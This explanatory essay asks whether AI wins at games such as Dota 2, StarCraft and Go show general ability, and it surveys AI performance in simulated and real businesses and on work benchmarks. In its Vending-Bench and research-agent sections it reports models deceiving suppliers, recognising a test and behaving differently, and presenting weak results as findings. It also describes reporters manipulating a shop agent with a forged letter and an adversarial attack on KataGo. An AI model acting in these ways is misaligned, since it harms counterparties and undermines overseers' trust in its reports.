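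OpenAI tried to enlarge the pool of heroes. In short experiments, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. But when the team spent several weeks training the system with up to 25, its play with the new heroes reached roughly the level of the top 5% of players and was not improving fast enough to reach professional standard before the match against OG. OpenAI thought the network might be too small, or that it needed more training to play the new heroes as well as the old ones. The win over OG is therefore strong evidence of the system's skill at a restricted version of Dota 2, but weaker evidence of its skill at the full game.

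A two-game match is also weak evidence of how well a program copes with unfamiliar tactics. OpenAI therefore let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days, and the program won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team quit before the end, sometimes before play had begun. OpenAI Five won 99.0% of the remaining games.

OpenAI Five lost its 42 games to 29 of the 3,193 teams that took part. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reports that one team won ten games in a row. A team with an even chance in each game would do that only about once in a thousand attempts, so this one had probably found a weakness it could exploit repeatedly. OpenAI Five did not learn during the event, so a tactic that worked once could keep working, whereas a human team would have changed its play long before the tenth loss.

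### AlphaStar and Honor of Kings

DeepMind's AlphaStar dealt with similar problems in StarCraft II, where each player commands a whole army. It learned partly from recorded human games and trained in a league of agents, some of which were there to find the others' weaknesses. It beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by five games to none each. In those matches it could see every part of the map outside the fog of war at once. DeepMind then prepared a version that had to move its view around the map as a person does, and MaNa beat it in a live game. One game is too few to show that the wider view decided the earlier matches, but the loss makes those wins harder to interpret.

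Tencent, the Chinese company that owns League of Legends' developer, Riot Games, went further than OpenAI in the number of characters its agents could play. By 2020 they could play 40 heroes in Honor of Kings, a five-against-five phone game. Tencent's researchers first trained several networks on fixed line-ups, then trained a single network to imitate them all, and finally trained that network further on random line-ups. Forty heroes allow about 214 billion pairs of teams, too many to evaluate one by one, so the system chose its heroes using a look-ahead search like AlphaGo's. The agents won nearly all their test games against professionals. This suggests that OpenAI's trouble with 25 heroes came from engineering and training time rather than a basic limit of the approach. But Tencent's agents were also specialised and learned from vast numbers of simulated games.

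### Musk's challenge to T1

In November 2025, Musk challenged the best human League of Legends team to a match in 2026 against Grok 5, a general-purpose model. Coleman's *The Worst News You've Ever Heard* quotes his condition that the model "can only look at the monitor with a camera". Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) adds that the model would react and click no faster than an average person, and that it would have to learn by reading and experimenting, without game-specific training data or access to the game's internal data.

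T1 replied "We are ready, R U?" It had just become the first team to win three League world championships in a row, according to Wildenhoff's *Elon Musk wants Grok 5 to play against the “best human team”* (2025). PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports* reported that Marc Merrill, a co-founder of Riot Games, answered "let's discuss". Some players were scornful. The former professional Yiliang "Doublelift" Peng promised to shave his head if he lost to Grok, Sheep Esports reported. Another player, Joedat "Voyboy" Esfahani, argued that League involved too many interactions and too much real teamwork for an AI to win at the highest level.

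A match within the year Musk named is now very unlikely. No news of one had appeared by early December 2026, and Grok 5 was still unreleased on 7 December, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* ("How strong can Grok 5 really be?", 2026). The model had been due in the first quarter of 2026, according to Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025). On 10 November, Musk said that its predecessor, Grok 4.8, had only just entered reinforcement learning, as EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports. He suggested the same day that Grok 5 might need another two or three months.

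### What a win by Grok would show

A win under Musk's conditions would be stronger evidence of general ability than OpenAI Five's win, mainly because of the rule about learning. A model that read about League, played it for a few weeks and then beat T1 would have to be very good at learning unfamiliar tasks. People would also use the same model to write software or summarise contracts, so its general abilities would have helped it win a game that nobody had built it to play.

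The limits on sight and speed would rule out simpler explanations for a win. Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, OG's captain, complained after the 2019 match that the machine could "out-reflex you over and over". OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, a little faster than the 250 typical of people in laboratory tests, and it never got tired or distracted. If a program had only ordinary reflexes, its wins would be more likely to come from better decisions.

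"Reading and experimenting" could include self-play, however, since self-play is a kind of experimenting. If xAI let Grok play millions of games and adjusted its parameters after each one, the result would be much like OpenAI Five, except that Grok would see the game through a camera. Anyone judging the match would need to know how many games Grok had played, and whether xAI had retrained it on them or only let it keep notes. The ban on League data would also be hard to check. Players have written about the game for more than fifteen years, and training data drawn from a large part of the internet probably includes thousands of their guides. That seems a fair advantage, since human professionals also read and watch a great deal, but it means that League would not be new to Grok.

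Speed is another difficulty. GPT-5.3 took more than five minutes to play a hand of poker, but a League player often has well under a second to respond. Musk has put Grok 5's size at 6 trillion parameters, nearly 40,000 times the size of OpenAI Five's network. The obvious solution is for the large model to choose the strategy while a small, fast program handles the clicking. If xAI trained the small program specially for League, a win might be largely due to that program, which would be a specialised agent like the earlier champions.

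The conditions also don't specify how Grok would play as a team of five. One model could control all five champions, or five copies could exchange detailed plans instantly, while T1's players have to talk to each other in the middle of a fight. A cap on the number of clicks also doesn't limit their accuracy, so a model that clicked as often as an ordinary person but never missed would still have an advantage in every fight.

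A loss would be much weaker evidence than a win, because T1 is so good, and a camera and slow reflexes are such handicaps, that almost any system would probably lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with broad ability to learn would have a 10% chance of beating T1 under these conditions, and a model without it a 1% chance. A win would then raise the probability that Grok had this ability from 50% to 91%, while a loss would lower it only to 48%.

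### Can a contest between a person and a machine be fair?

Canaan and colleagues argue that no contest between a person and a program can be completely fair. They start from the idea, common in sport, that a competition is unfair if one side gets a large advantage from something that shouldn't affect the game. What should affect it depends on the game. Strength should decide a weightlifting contest, but it would be absurd for a chess tournament to give extra pieces to whoever could lift the most. They then list seven ways in which a person and a program may differ. The table shows how these apply to OpenAI Five and to Musk's proposal.

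| Kind of fairness | OpenAI Five | Grok 5 under Musk's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Input: what each side can see | Exact values for every visible unit at once | A camera pointed at the monitor |
| Output: how each side can act | Direct choice of action and target, with fast and steady reactions | Average human reactions and click rate; accuracy and teamwork not covered |
| Experience: time spent playing | 45,000 years | "Experimenting", with no stated limit |
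| Knowledge: facts and strategies supplied by others | Hand-written rules for items and abilities | Reading allowed; no training data specific to League |
| Computing power | Thousands of processors in training | No limit |
| Psychology: nerves and tiredness | None | None |
| Common sense: knowledge of the wider world | None | A great deal, from training on text and images |

Contests between people usually have rules about input and output, for instance on equipment or drugs, but people treat differences in the other five as part of a player's skill. A human who has practised more or stays calmer under pressure deserves to win, but the human side is likely to complain when a machine has the same advantages.

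Canaan and colleagues argue that removing the differences one at a time doesn't solve the problem. In chess, a program can try thousands of lines of play, while tournament rules forbid a person from moving pieces on a spare board. If people could use aids to compensate, someone might eventually use the same program, which would then be playing against itself. If the program instead had to give up every technique that seemed like mere calculation, it couldn't play at all, because everything a computer does is calculation. They conclude that only a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human could compete with people on completely equal terms.

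Musk's conditions partly bear this out. They address input well, output and knowledge partly, and experience, computing power and nerves hardly at all. According to Supercar Blondie's *Grok 5 is set to play League of Legends*, Musk also suggested having robots use a mouse and keyboard, which would make output more equal still. But if the robots did this badly, the match would become a test of their hands. Canaan and colleagues make a similar point about vision. If every game-playing program had to start from the screen, researchers could make little progress on strategy until they had solved computer vision. The row on common sense has changed the most since 2019, when they could say that it heavily favoured people. People know without being told that coins are worth collecting and fire is worth avoiding, but general-purpose models now have this knowledge too.

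Unfair contests can still be useful evidence, and Canaan and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They think faster reactions or access to more information may be exactly what someone wants from a machine that does real work. But they also hold that success in a single game can't establish human-level intelligence, because contests differ in so many ways. That conclusion is right, though mainly because even a perfectly fair win would not show whether the skill transfers. If a program with inhumanly fast reactions learned League from twenty games, that would be impressive evidence of general learning. An unfair advantage weakens the evidence for a particular ability when it offers another explanation for what looks like that ability. Fast reflexes therefore seriously weaken a claim about strategy, but they matter much less to a claim about learning from little experience, which depends mostly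 on the hours of practice.

League's frequent patches offer a way to control for practice. Riot could give both sides a version with several new champions and altered rules a week before the match, and limit Grok to as many practice games as T1's players could fit into that week. Both sides would still have years of older knowledge, T1 from playing and Grok from reading, but neither could have practised the new parts beforehand. Grok's results with the new champions could then be compared with its results with the old ones.

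## Is a real economy the next game in the series?

Musk's series ends with reality, and the economy is the part of reality that most resembles a game, because a company's profit looks like a score. But an economy differs from Dota 2 in more than size. Its conditions can change without warning. Riot publishes notes with every League of Legends patch, so both teams can read the new rules before they play, but a business may get no notice before a supplier goes bankrupt, a rival opens across the street, or a government imposes a tariff.

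OpenAI Five's programmers knew every action it could take, but nobody can list every legal move in a real economy. A shopkeeper can raise prices, rent out the back room or campaign against a tariff. People also disagree about how to score the results. Cutting staff can raise a shop's profit this year and lose it customers the next, and its owner, employees and neighbours may each judge the result differently.

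For reinforcement learning, the biggest difference between a game and a real economy is how easily a program can practise. OpenAI Five could practise on many copies of the real game at once, but nobody can copy the economy. Programmers can simulate customers, but simulated customers respond to prices only in ways the programmers thought of. A program that practises in a real shop gets only one year of experience per year, and its mistakes cost somebody real money.

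Other people also adapt to what the program does. Poker players adapt too, but in two-player poker an equilibrium strategy protects against anything the opponent can do within the rules. In an economy, a rival firm can copy a product, buy the only supplier or lobby for a new law. The economist Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976 that a reliable pattern in past data may vanish once a government bases a policy on it, because people change their behaviour in response.

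### Closed and open systems

In *Open-Ended AI*, Kasparov calls chess, Go and Dota *closed systems* because people give the machine its rules and its target. In an *open-ended system*, the machine would have to work out for itself what matters. Kasparov argues that there is "no automatic transfer" of knowledge from closed systems to open-ended ones. He also says machines can produce questions but can't tell which ones are relevant, and he doubts they will learn to ask the right ones in the foreseeable future.

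Even if transfer isn't "automatic", people can still apply a method from one kind of system to the other, as OpenAI did when it used its Dota 2 training system on a robotic hand. Kasparov's objection therefore applies mainly to the strong reading of the argument from games, that the trained agents themselves are becoming general.

Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) make a related argument in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* about what a game would need to test generality. They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness that remains however well a player knows the game, such as the roll of a die. *Epistemic* uncertainty is ignorance that more play can remove, such as not yet knowing how good a move is. *Knightian* uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, covers events to which nobody can assign odds.

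Self-play deals with the first two kinds, given enough games, but it doesn't help with the third, because the agent cannot practise for a change that nobody has imagined. Samothrakis and colleagues therefore propose games in which the available actions, their effects, the rewards and what the player sees can all change abruptly at any point. In one example, the rook suddenly starts to move like a bishop during a chess game. In a more extreme one, an agent that has learned only backgammon has to switch to checkers with whatever pieces are left on the board.

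They also outline a two-stage test. In the first stage, an agent trained on ordinary chess plays variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the starting position. In the second, it plays poker and backgammon after seeing only five to ten demonstration games, with no simulator for searching ahead. Earlier contests in general game playing usually gave agents a model of each game, and Samothrakis and colleagues argue that this solved much of the problem for the agents.

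Their definition doesn't quite capture their idea. A game in which the rook's move has a one-in-ten chance of changing each turn meets the definition, but an agent could learn those odds like any others. A laboratory could also generate thousands of similar rule changes and train an agent on them, which would turn the surprises into ordinary risk. And the surprises don't have to come mid-game, since a game with fixed rules can also test generality if the agent hasn't trained on it.

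Samothrakis and colleagues also pointed to slow progress in robotics and self-driving cars as a sign that the real world changes in ways that statistical methods can't handle. The part about cars now looks wrong. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives self-driving cars as an example of a technology that people resist although it is safer than human drivers. Roads are open-ended in Kasparov's sense, but enough of what happens on them repeats for machines to learn to drive well.

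### Can an economy be cut into tasks?

Much other work is repetitive too, which suggests a reply to Kasparov. The economy as a whole may be open-ended while most of its tasks are nearly closed. A software company, for example, needs code that passes its tests, accounts that balance and web pages that load. Somebody can write a program to check each of these, and a lab can use the results to train a model, much as it would use the score in a game.

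Somebody still has to choose the tasks, notice when they no longer serve their purpose and fit the results together. AI could do most of the economy's work without coping with open-ended problems if this work is a small share of the total, but rapid progress on separate tasks would change much less if the share is large. The size of that share is an empirical question, and researchers have tested AI on economic activity ranging from pure simulation to real paid work.

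### Simulated economies

*The AI Economist* (2020), by Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce, put an economy inside a game. Four simulated workers moved around a grid, collected wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. Some had more building skill and so earned more per house. A separate program, the planner, set a tax rate for each income bracket and shared the revenue equally. The workers learned by reinforcement learning to earn as much as possible for little effort, while the planner learned to maximise

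equality × productivity

Productivity is the workers' total income. Equality is 1 when all incomes are the same and 0 when one worker has everything. If each of four workers earns 10, productivity is 40 and equality is 1, so the planner's score, the product of the two, is 40. If they earn 5, 10, 15 and 50, productivity doubles to 80 but equality falls to 0.42, so the score is about 33. Many people would disagree about which economy is better. Zheng and colleagues, not the program, made that judgment when they chose the formula.

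The planner's taxes scored 16% higher than those from a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The workers adapted to the taxes, for example by earning a lot in one period and little in the next to lower their bills, and the planner learned to allow for this. But the planner's lead over Saez's formula depended on workers behaving like the simulated ones. When Zheng and colleagues tried an AI tax policy on human players in a simpler version of the game, it achieved about the same balance of equality and productivity as the formula.

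General-purpose models have since become the players in such simulations. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by having it run businesses, released Vending-Bench in 2025. A model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine, emails suppliers to buy stock, sets prices and pays a small daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original tests, finished with about $2,200 on average, while one human player finished with $844. Every model also had runs that collapsed. In one, Claude treated its business as closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

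The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year, and the model's score is its bank balance at the end. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds four games in which three models ran competing machines at the same location.

| Model | Average balance, playing alone | Average balance, competing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
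| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

In November 2025 the leading score was about $5,500, and the best result nearly tripled within a year. Models now stay coherent through thousands of messages and decisions, which is real progress on long tasks. They probably still play far from perfectly, since Andon Labs estimated at launch that a good strategy would make about $63,000.

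Andon Labs also found that all three newer models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to bargain with, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A real supplier might sue or stop delivering, so a strategy that scores higher in the simulator could ruin a real shop.

Claude Fable 5.2 had a different problem, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) ("AI runs a vending machine for a year; Claude guesses it's in an exam and ranks 12th"). The model recognized that it was in a test and recalled details of the benchmark's paper, such as how each product's sales depended on its price. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It was partly right, because the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers. But it bargained weakly and placed only small orders,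 so it missed wholesale discounts. Knowing that chess is a game doesn't hurt a chess player, but recognizing the test may have made one of the strongest public models worse at business. Its twelfth place may therefore be weak evidence of how it would run a real shop.

### Real shops and real money

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and asked people from Andon Labs to do the physical work. It found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order dangerous items. But it sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15, Claudius only said it would keep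 the request in mind. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800.

A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models, better record-keeping software and a second agent as chief executive. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. These procedures made the job more closed, but customers could still get around the rules. When the Wall Street Journal hosted a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away its stock, including a games console, and it lost more than $1,000.

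Like the team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row, these customers looked for a weakness and kept using it. But they had more methods to choose from. One of the reporters showed the AI something like a forged letter from its board of directors, which a Dota 2 player can't do.

In Project Deal in 2026, Anthropic also tested a market with models on both sides. Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Stronger models got better prices, and the people with weaker ones mostly didn't notice. Bargaining over a second-hand bicycle is a fairly closed task, because both sides know what is for sale and a deal ends in an agreed price.

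Inventing a business is much more open. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first results. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, and each business had $1,000, a bank account and a web browser. The models could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

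All 15 businesses lost money. One called Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503, and another called Santa Picked Up made four and lost $177. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. It spent only about $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service. A model that spent nothing would have beaten all the models, just as an Atari program could get a respectable score at *Tennis* by hardly playing.

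Few human founders would make a profit in their first 77 hours either, so the result doesn't show that the models can't run a business. The ranking also means little when the winner is the model that attempted the least, and a longer contest would be much more informative.

### Tests of paid work

Other researchers have tested models on the work that employees and freelancers do. OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief, an engineering design or a nursing care plan. A typical task takes a person about seven hours. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

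At GDPval's launch, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of cases. By April 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. These are striking results for tasks people are paid to do, but each task comes with complete instructions and the necessary files, and the model delivers its work only once. The brief doesn't change halfway through, and the model doesn't have to discover that the client asked for the wrong thing.

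The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released a month after GDPval, produced very different results. It consists of 240 freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animated videos and small video games, which took people almost 29 hours and cost about $630 on average. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best agent, Manus, succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. That result is more than a year old and is weak evidence about current models. But in the autumn when both benchmarks came out, AI seemed able to do almost half of the economy's work or almost none of it, depending on the tasks and the standard.

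Neither sample covers the whole economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise benchmarks that choose fields by their share of GDP, because the best models are too expensive for many ordinary tasks. Their own test has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design, biology and law. It omits government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering. This choice of fields makes sense for someone deciding which model to buy, but it is less useful for judging generality because it leaves out work where they expect AI to matter less.

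A more direct approach is to give models work that needs doing anyway. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities. Epoch is one small organisation and can't represent all employers, but its staff know what the work is for, whereas graders of ready-made tasks often don't.

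### How long a task can models do?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's *time horizon* on work tasks, which resembles the horizon of a game. It is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model works, which is usually much less.

METR has skilled people do each task and records how long they take. It then fits a curve like the one in item response theory, with human time as the measure of difficulty. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task is

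1 / (1 + e^(−a(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

where *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the model's time horizon and *a* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *a* is 0.6, an invented value, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would complete 80% of tasks that take a person about five and a half hours.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons on METR's tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. If the trend continued for another year, the horizon would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

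Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, so this finding has little bearing on the curve's growth since March 2025.

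The human times are also uncertain, because some people fail a task and some tasks are never completed by anyone who tries them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for this in several ways, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain than this rate of progress. If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. A stated horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

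The tasks limit what the horizon can show about the economy. Most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls them much "cleaner" than real jobs. Each comes with full instructions and a clear test of success. The human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than an employee who knows it well. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

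METR doesn't count a job as a long task if it is long only because it is repetitive. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. The reply that economies can be divided into tasks is therefore strongest for work where a model's time horizon matters least. A model needs a long horizon for work that is hard to divide, such as finding faults in a complicated system when each repair reveals another.

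*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports far shorter time horizons for work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may arise because employees give models harder work as the models improve, which holds the success rate down. But a thirtyfold difference is too large to ignore when using METR's trend to predict what models will do in a company.

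### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor and colleagues think there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is *verifiable* if someone can state an easy-to-apply test of success in advance, such as whether a program runs faster. It is *open-ended* if part of the work is deciding what counts as success.

They rely partly on an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The experimenters gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computers for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work closely. Because the papers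 were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored two and one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents had chosen promising ideas, close to those of the human authors, but tested them on tiny datasets and then presented the weak results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half their budget. When reviews by other AI systems criticised the research, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

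This resembles Kasparov's prediction, though the agents were better at asking relevant questions than he predicted. They failed mostly at recognising when an answer was good enough and when to start again. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. But the failures were clear enough that blind grading would probably not have reversed the verdict.

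METR's update offers some evidence on whether the gap is growing. Besides its checkable tasks, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the latest models' test designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so models are improving at open-ended work too.

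A tenfold increase in time horizon and a step up on a four- or five-word scale have no common unit, so nobody can yet say which is rising faster. There is good evidence that a gap exists, but much weaker evidence that it is growing. Even a stable gap matters to Musk's argument, because every game in the series is on the verifiable side, ending with a result that both players accept.

### Did any of these systems get there by way of games?

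The AI Economist drew more on game-playing AI than the other systems here, and it was also the least connected to real money. It trained its workers and planner with proximal policy optimisation, the method behind OpenAI Five, and it needed a simulator that could run the same economy repeatedly.

The models that run shops and write legal briefs learned mainly from text. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then improved them, especially at coding and maths. None was built from the trained networks of AlphaZero or OpenAI Five. Samothrakis and colleagues observe that the arrival of large language models drew AI researchers away from games and towards learning from vast amounts of data.

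The timing doesn't fit a single series either. People were paying for models' help with office work in 2023, two years before a program surpassed the best Stratego players. In 2026 the same models could complete many day-long software tasks and still lose money on funeral programmes. Some work in an economy is easier for AI than some board games, and some is harder than any board game, so a whole economy can't be placed at the end of a single series. AI has entered the economy fastest in software, where the work is unusually like a game because a program either passes or fails its tests and a model can try again thousands of times at little cost.

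## Does an agent trained on some games play others well?

If wins at games mean that AI systems themselves are becoming general, an agent that has learned some games should have a head start at others. Researchers have tested this with slightly changed versions of games an agent already knows, with new levels, and with games it has never played. Specialised agents often fail even when a familiar game is slightly changed. Agents trained on many games do better, and the reasons matter to Musk's argument.

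### Small changes to Atari games

In the Atari game *Breakout*, a player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. *Schema Networks* (2017) reports that a standard reinforcement learning agent trained on the ordinary game struggled to adapt to altered versions, including one with the paddle a few pixels higher. A program that learned explicit rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball hits a brick, did better on every altered version.

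In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) trained an agent to play *Breakout*, where it scored 302. When they added a rectangle, a moving square, green lines or diagonal stripes to the background, its score fell to between 0 and 3, even though none of these changes affected the ball or the bricks. Training the agent further on the altered game took at least as long as training a new one from scratch, and sometimes the earlier training hindered learning.

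Gamrian and Goldberg also trained a second network to redraw each altered frame in the style of the original game, and showed the redrawn frames to the same agent. The agent scored between 300 and 362 without further practice at playing. It had kept its skill but could use it only when the screen looked almost exactly as it had in training. An agent can therefore fail at a new game because of how it processes images, even if what it has learned about playing would still work.

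In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) mostly made games easier, because a drop in score is less surprising if the altered game is harder. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. In *Pong*, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, but in one variation it stands still after returning a shot. Agents do badly at this version because they have learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. That shortcut works in the ordinary game, so a high score there doesn't reveal it.

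Every type of agent tested scored much lower on the variations, across 17 games. In a separate study, 128 volunteers each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes and later played a variation of it, and they generally kept up their scores. This probably exaggerates the contrast a little, because the people played variations on which most of the agents had done badly. IMPALA, an agent with a more elaborate network, also lost much of its skill on the variations, but it had started so far above expert human level that its average score stayed above that level.

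### How many levels does an agent need?

The agents in these studies had *overfitted*, meaning they had learned details of their training examples that don't hold elsewhere. For years this was easy to miss because researchers usually trained and tested Atari agents on the same levels.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured generalization with CoinRun, a simple game they had designed at OpenAI. A character runs from left to right, avoiding obstacles, to reach a coin. A computer generates the levels, so researchers have a practically endless supply and can reserve some for testing. Cobbe and colleagues gave every agent 256 million steps of practice but varied the number of levels it practised on. The table gives the percentage of levels completed by agents with a small network and with a larger one.

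| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

An agent trained on only 100 levels plays each of them thousands of times, so it can learn to jump when a particular crate appears without learning how close to get to an obstacle before jumping. The small network completed nearly all of its 100 training levels this way but failed a third of the new ones. When it trained on 16,000 levels, there were too many to memorise. Its score on the training levels fell by ten points and its score on new levels rose by 21, which narrowed the gap from 33 points to less than two.

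How much variety an agent needs doesn't depend in any obvious way on how many choices a game offers. Cobbe and colleagues also tested agents on random mazes, where an agent has at most four possible moves and sees only the squares around it. After training on 4,000 mazes, the gap was still 15 points, compared with two for the larger network at CoinRun. The gap fell below one point only after training on 64,000 mazes.

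OpenAI followed CoinRun with Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents it as a way to test both generalisation and how much practice an agent needs. In the standard test, an agent trains on 200 levels of a game's easy version or 500 of its hard version, then plays levels drawn from the full range. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that leading methods did significantly worse on the test levels in all 16 games, so CoinRun was not a special case. But Procgen measures only near transfer, because each game has its own agent and the rules stay the same from one level to the next.

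Agents that start training with some knowledge seem to overfit less. In *Witness* (2026), a model that could already complete a few puzzle levels trained on fixed sets of levels and also improved on new levels with the same rules. The researchers concluded that they didn't need more levels and could focus on adding games with different rules.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

A program can be superhuman at Go and still have a weakness that an amateur can exploit. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, which had learned largely by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. Their program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

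The opposing program won by letting KataGo build a ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring, not by playing Go well. In Go, a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it, and KataGo didn't seem to detect the threat to a ring-shaped group until it was too late to save the stones. The same trick worked on other leading Go programs without further training. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, learned it by studying the opposing program's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based player without a computer's help.

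Self-play probably explains this weakness, because a program that plays copies of itself sees mainly the positions its own style produces, and large rings are rare among them. Millions of practice games can therefore leave parts of the game almost unexplored. KataGo's developers later added positions with large rings to its training, which helped against the original attack. In 2024, members of the same research group tested this defence and two others, and newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring trick.

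AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, but an amateur later beat the same kind of program at the same game, under the same rules. Together, the results show that such a program can be very skilled in the positions that normally arise without being skilled across the whole game. A game with more freedom has more room for such gaps, so winning it can be a less reliable sign of mastery.

### Does chess make people better at other things?

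Learning a game also improves people's other abilities less than they tend to assume. Strong chess players score somewhat higher on intelligence tests than people who don't play, but that may be because people who do well on such tests are more likely to take up chess and stick with it. To find out whether chess itself improves other abilities, researchers have to teach it to some people and not to others.

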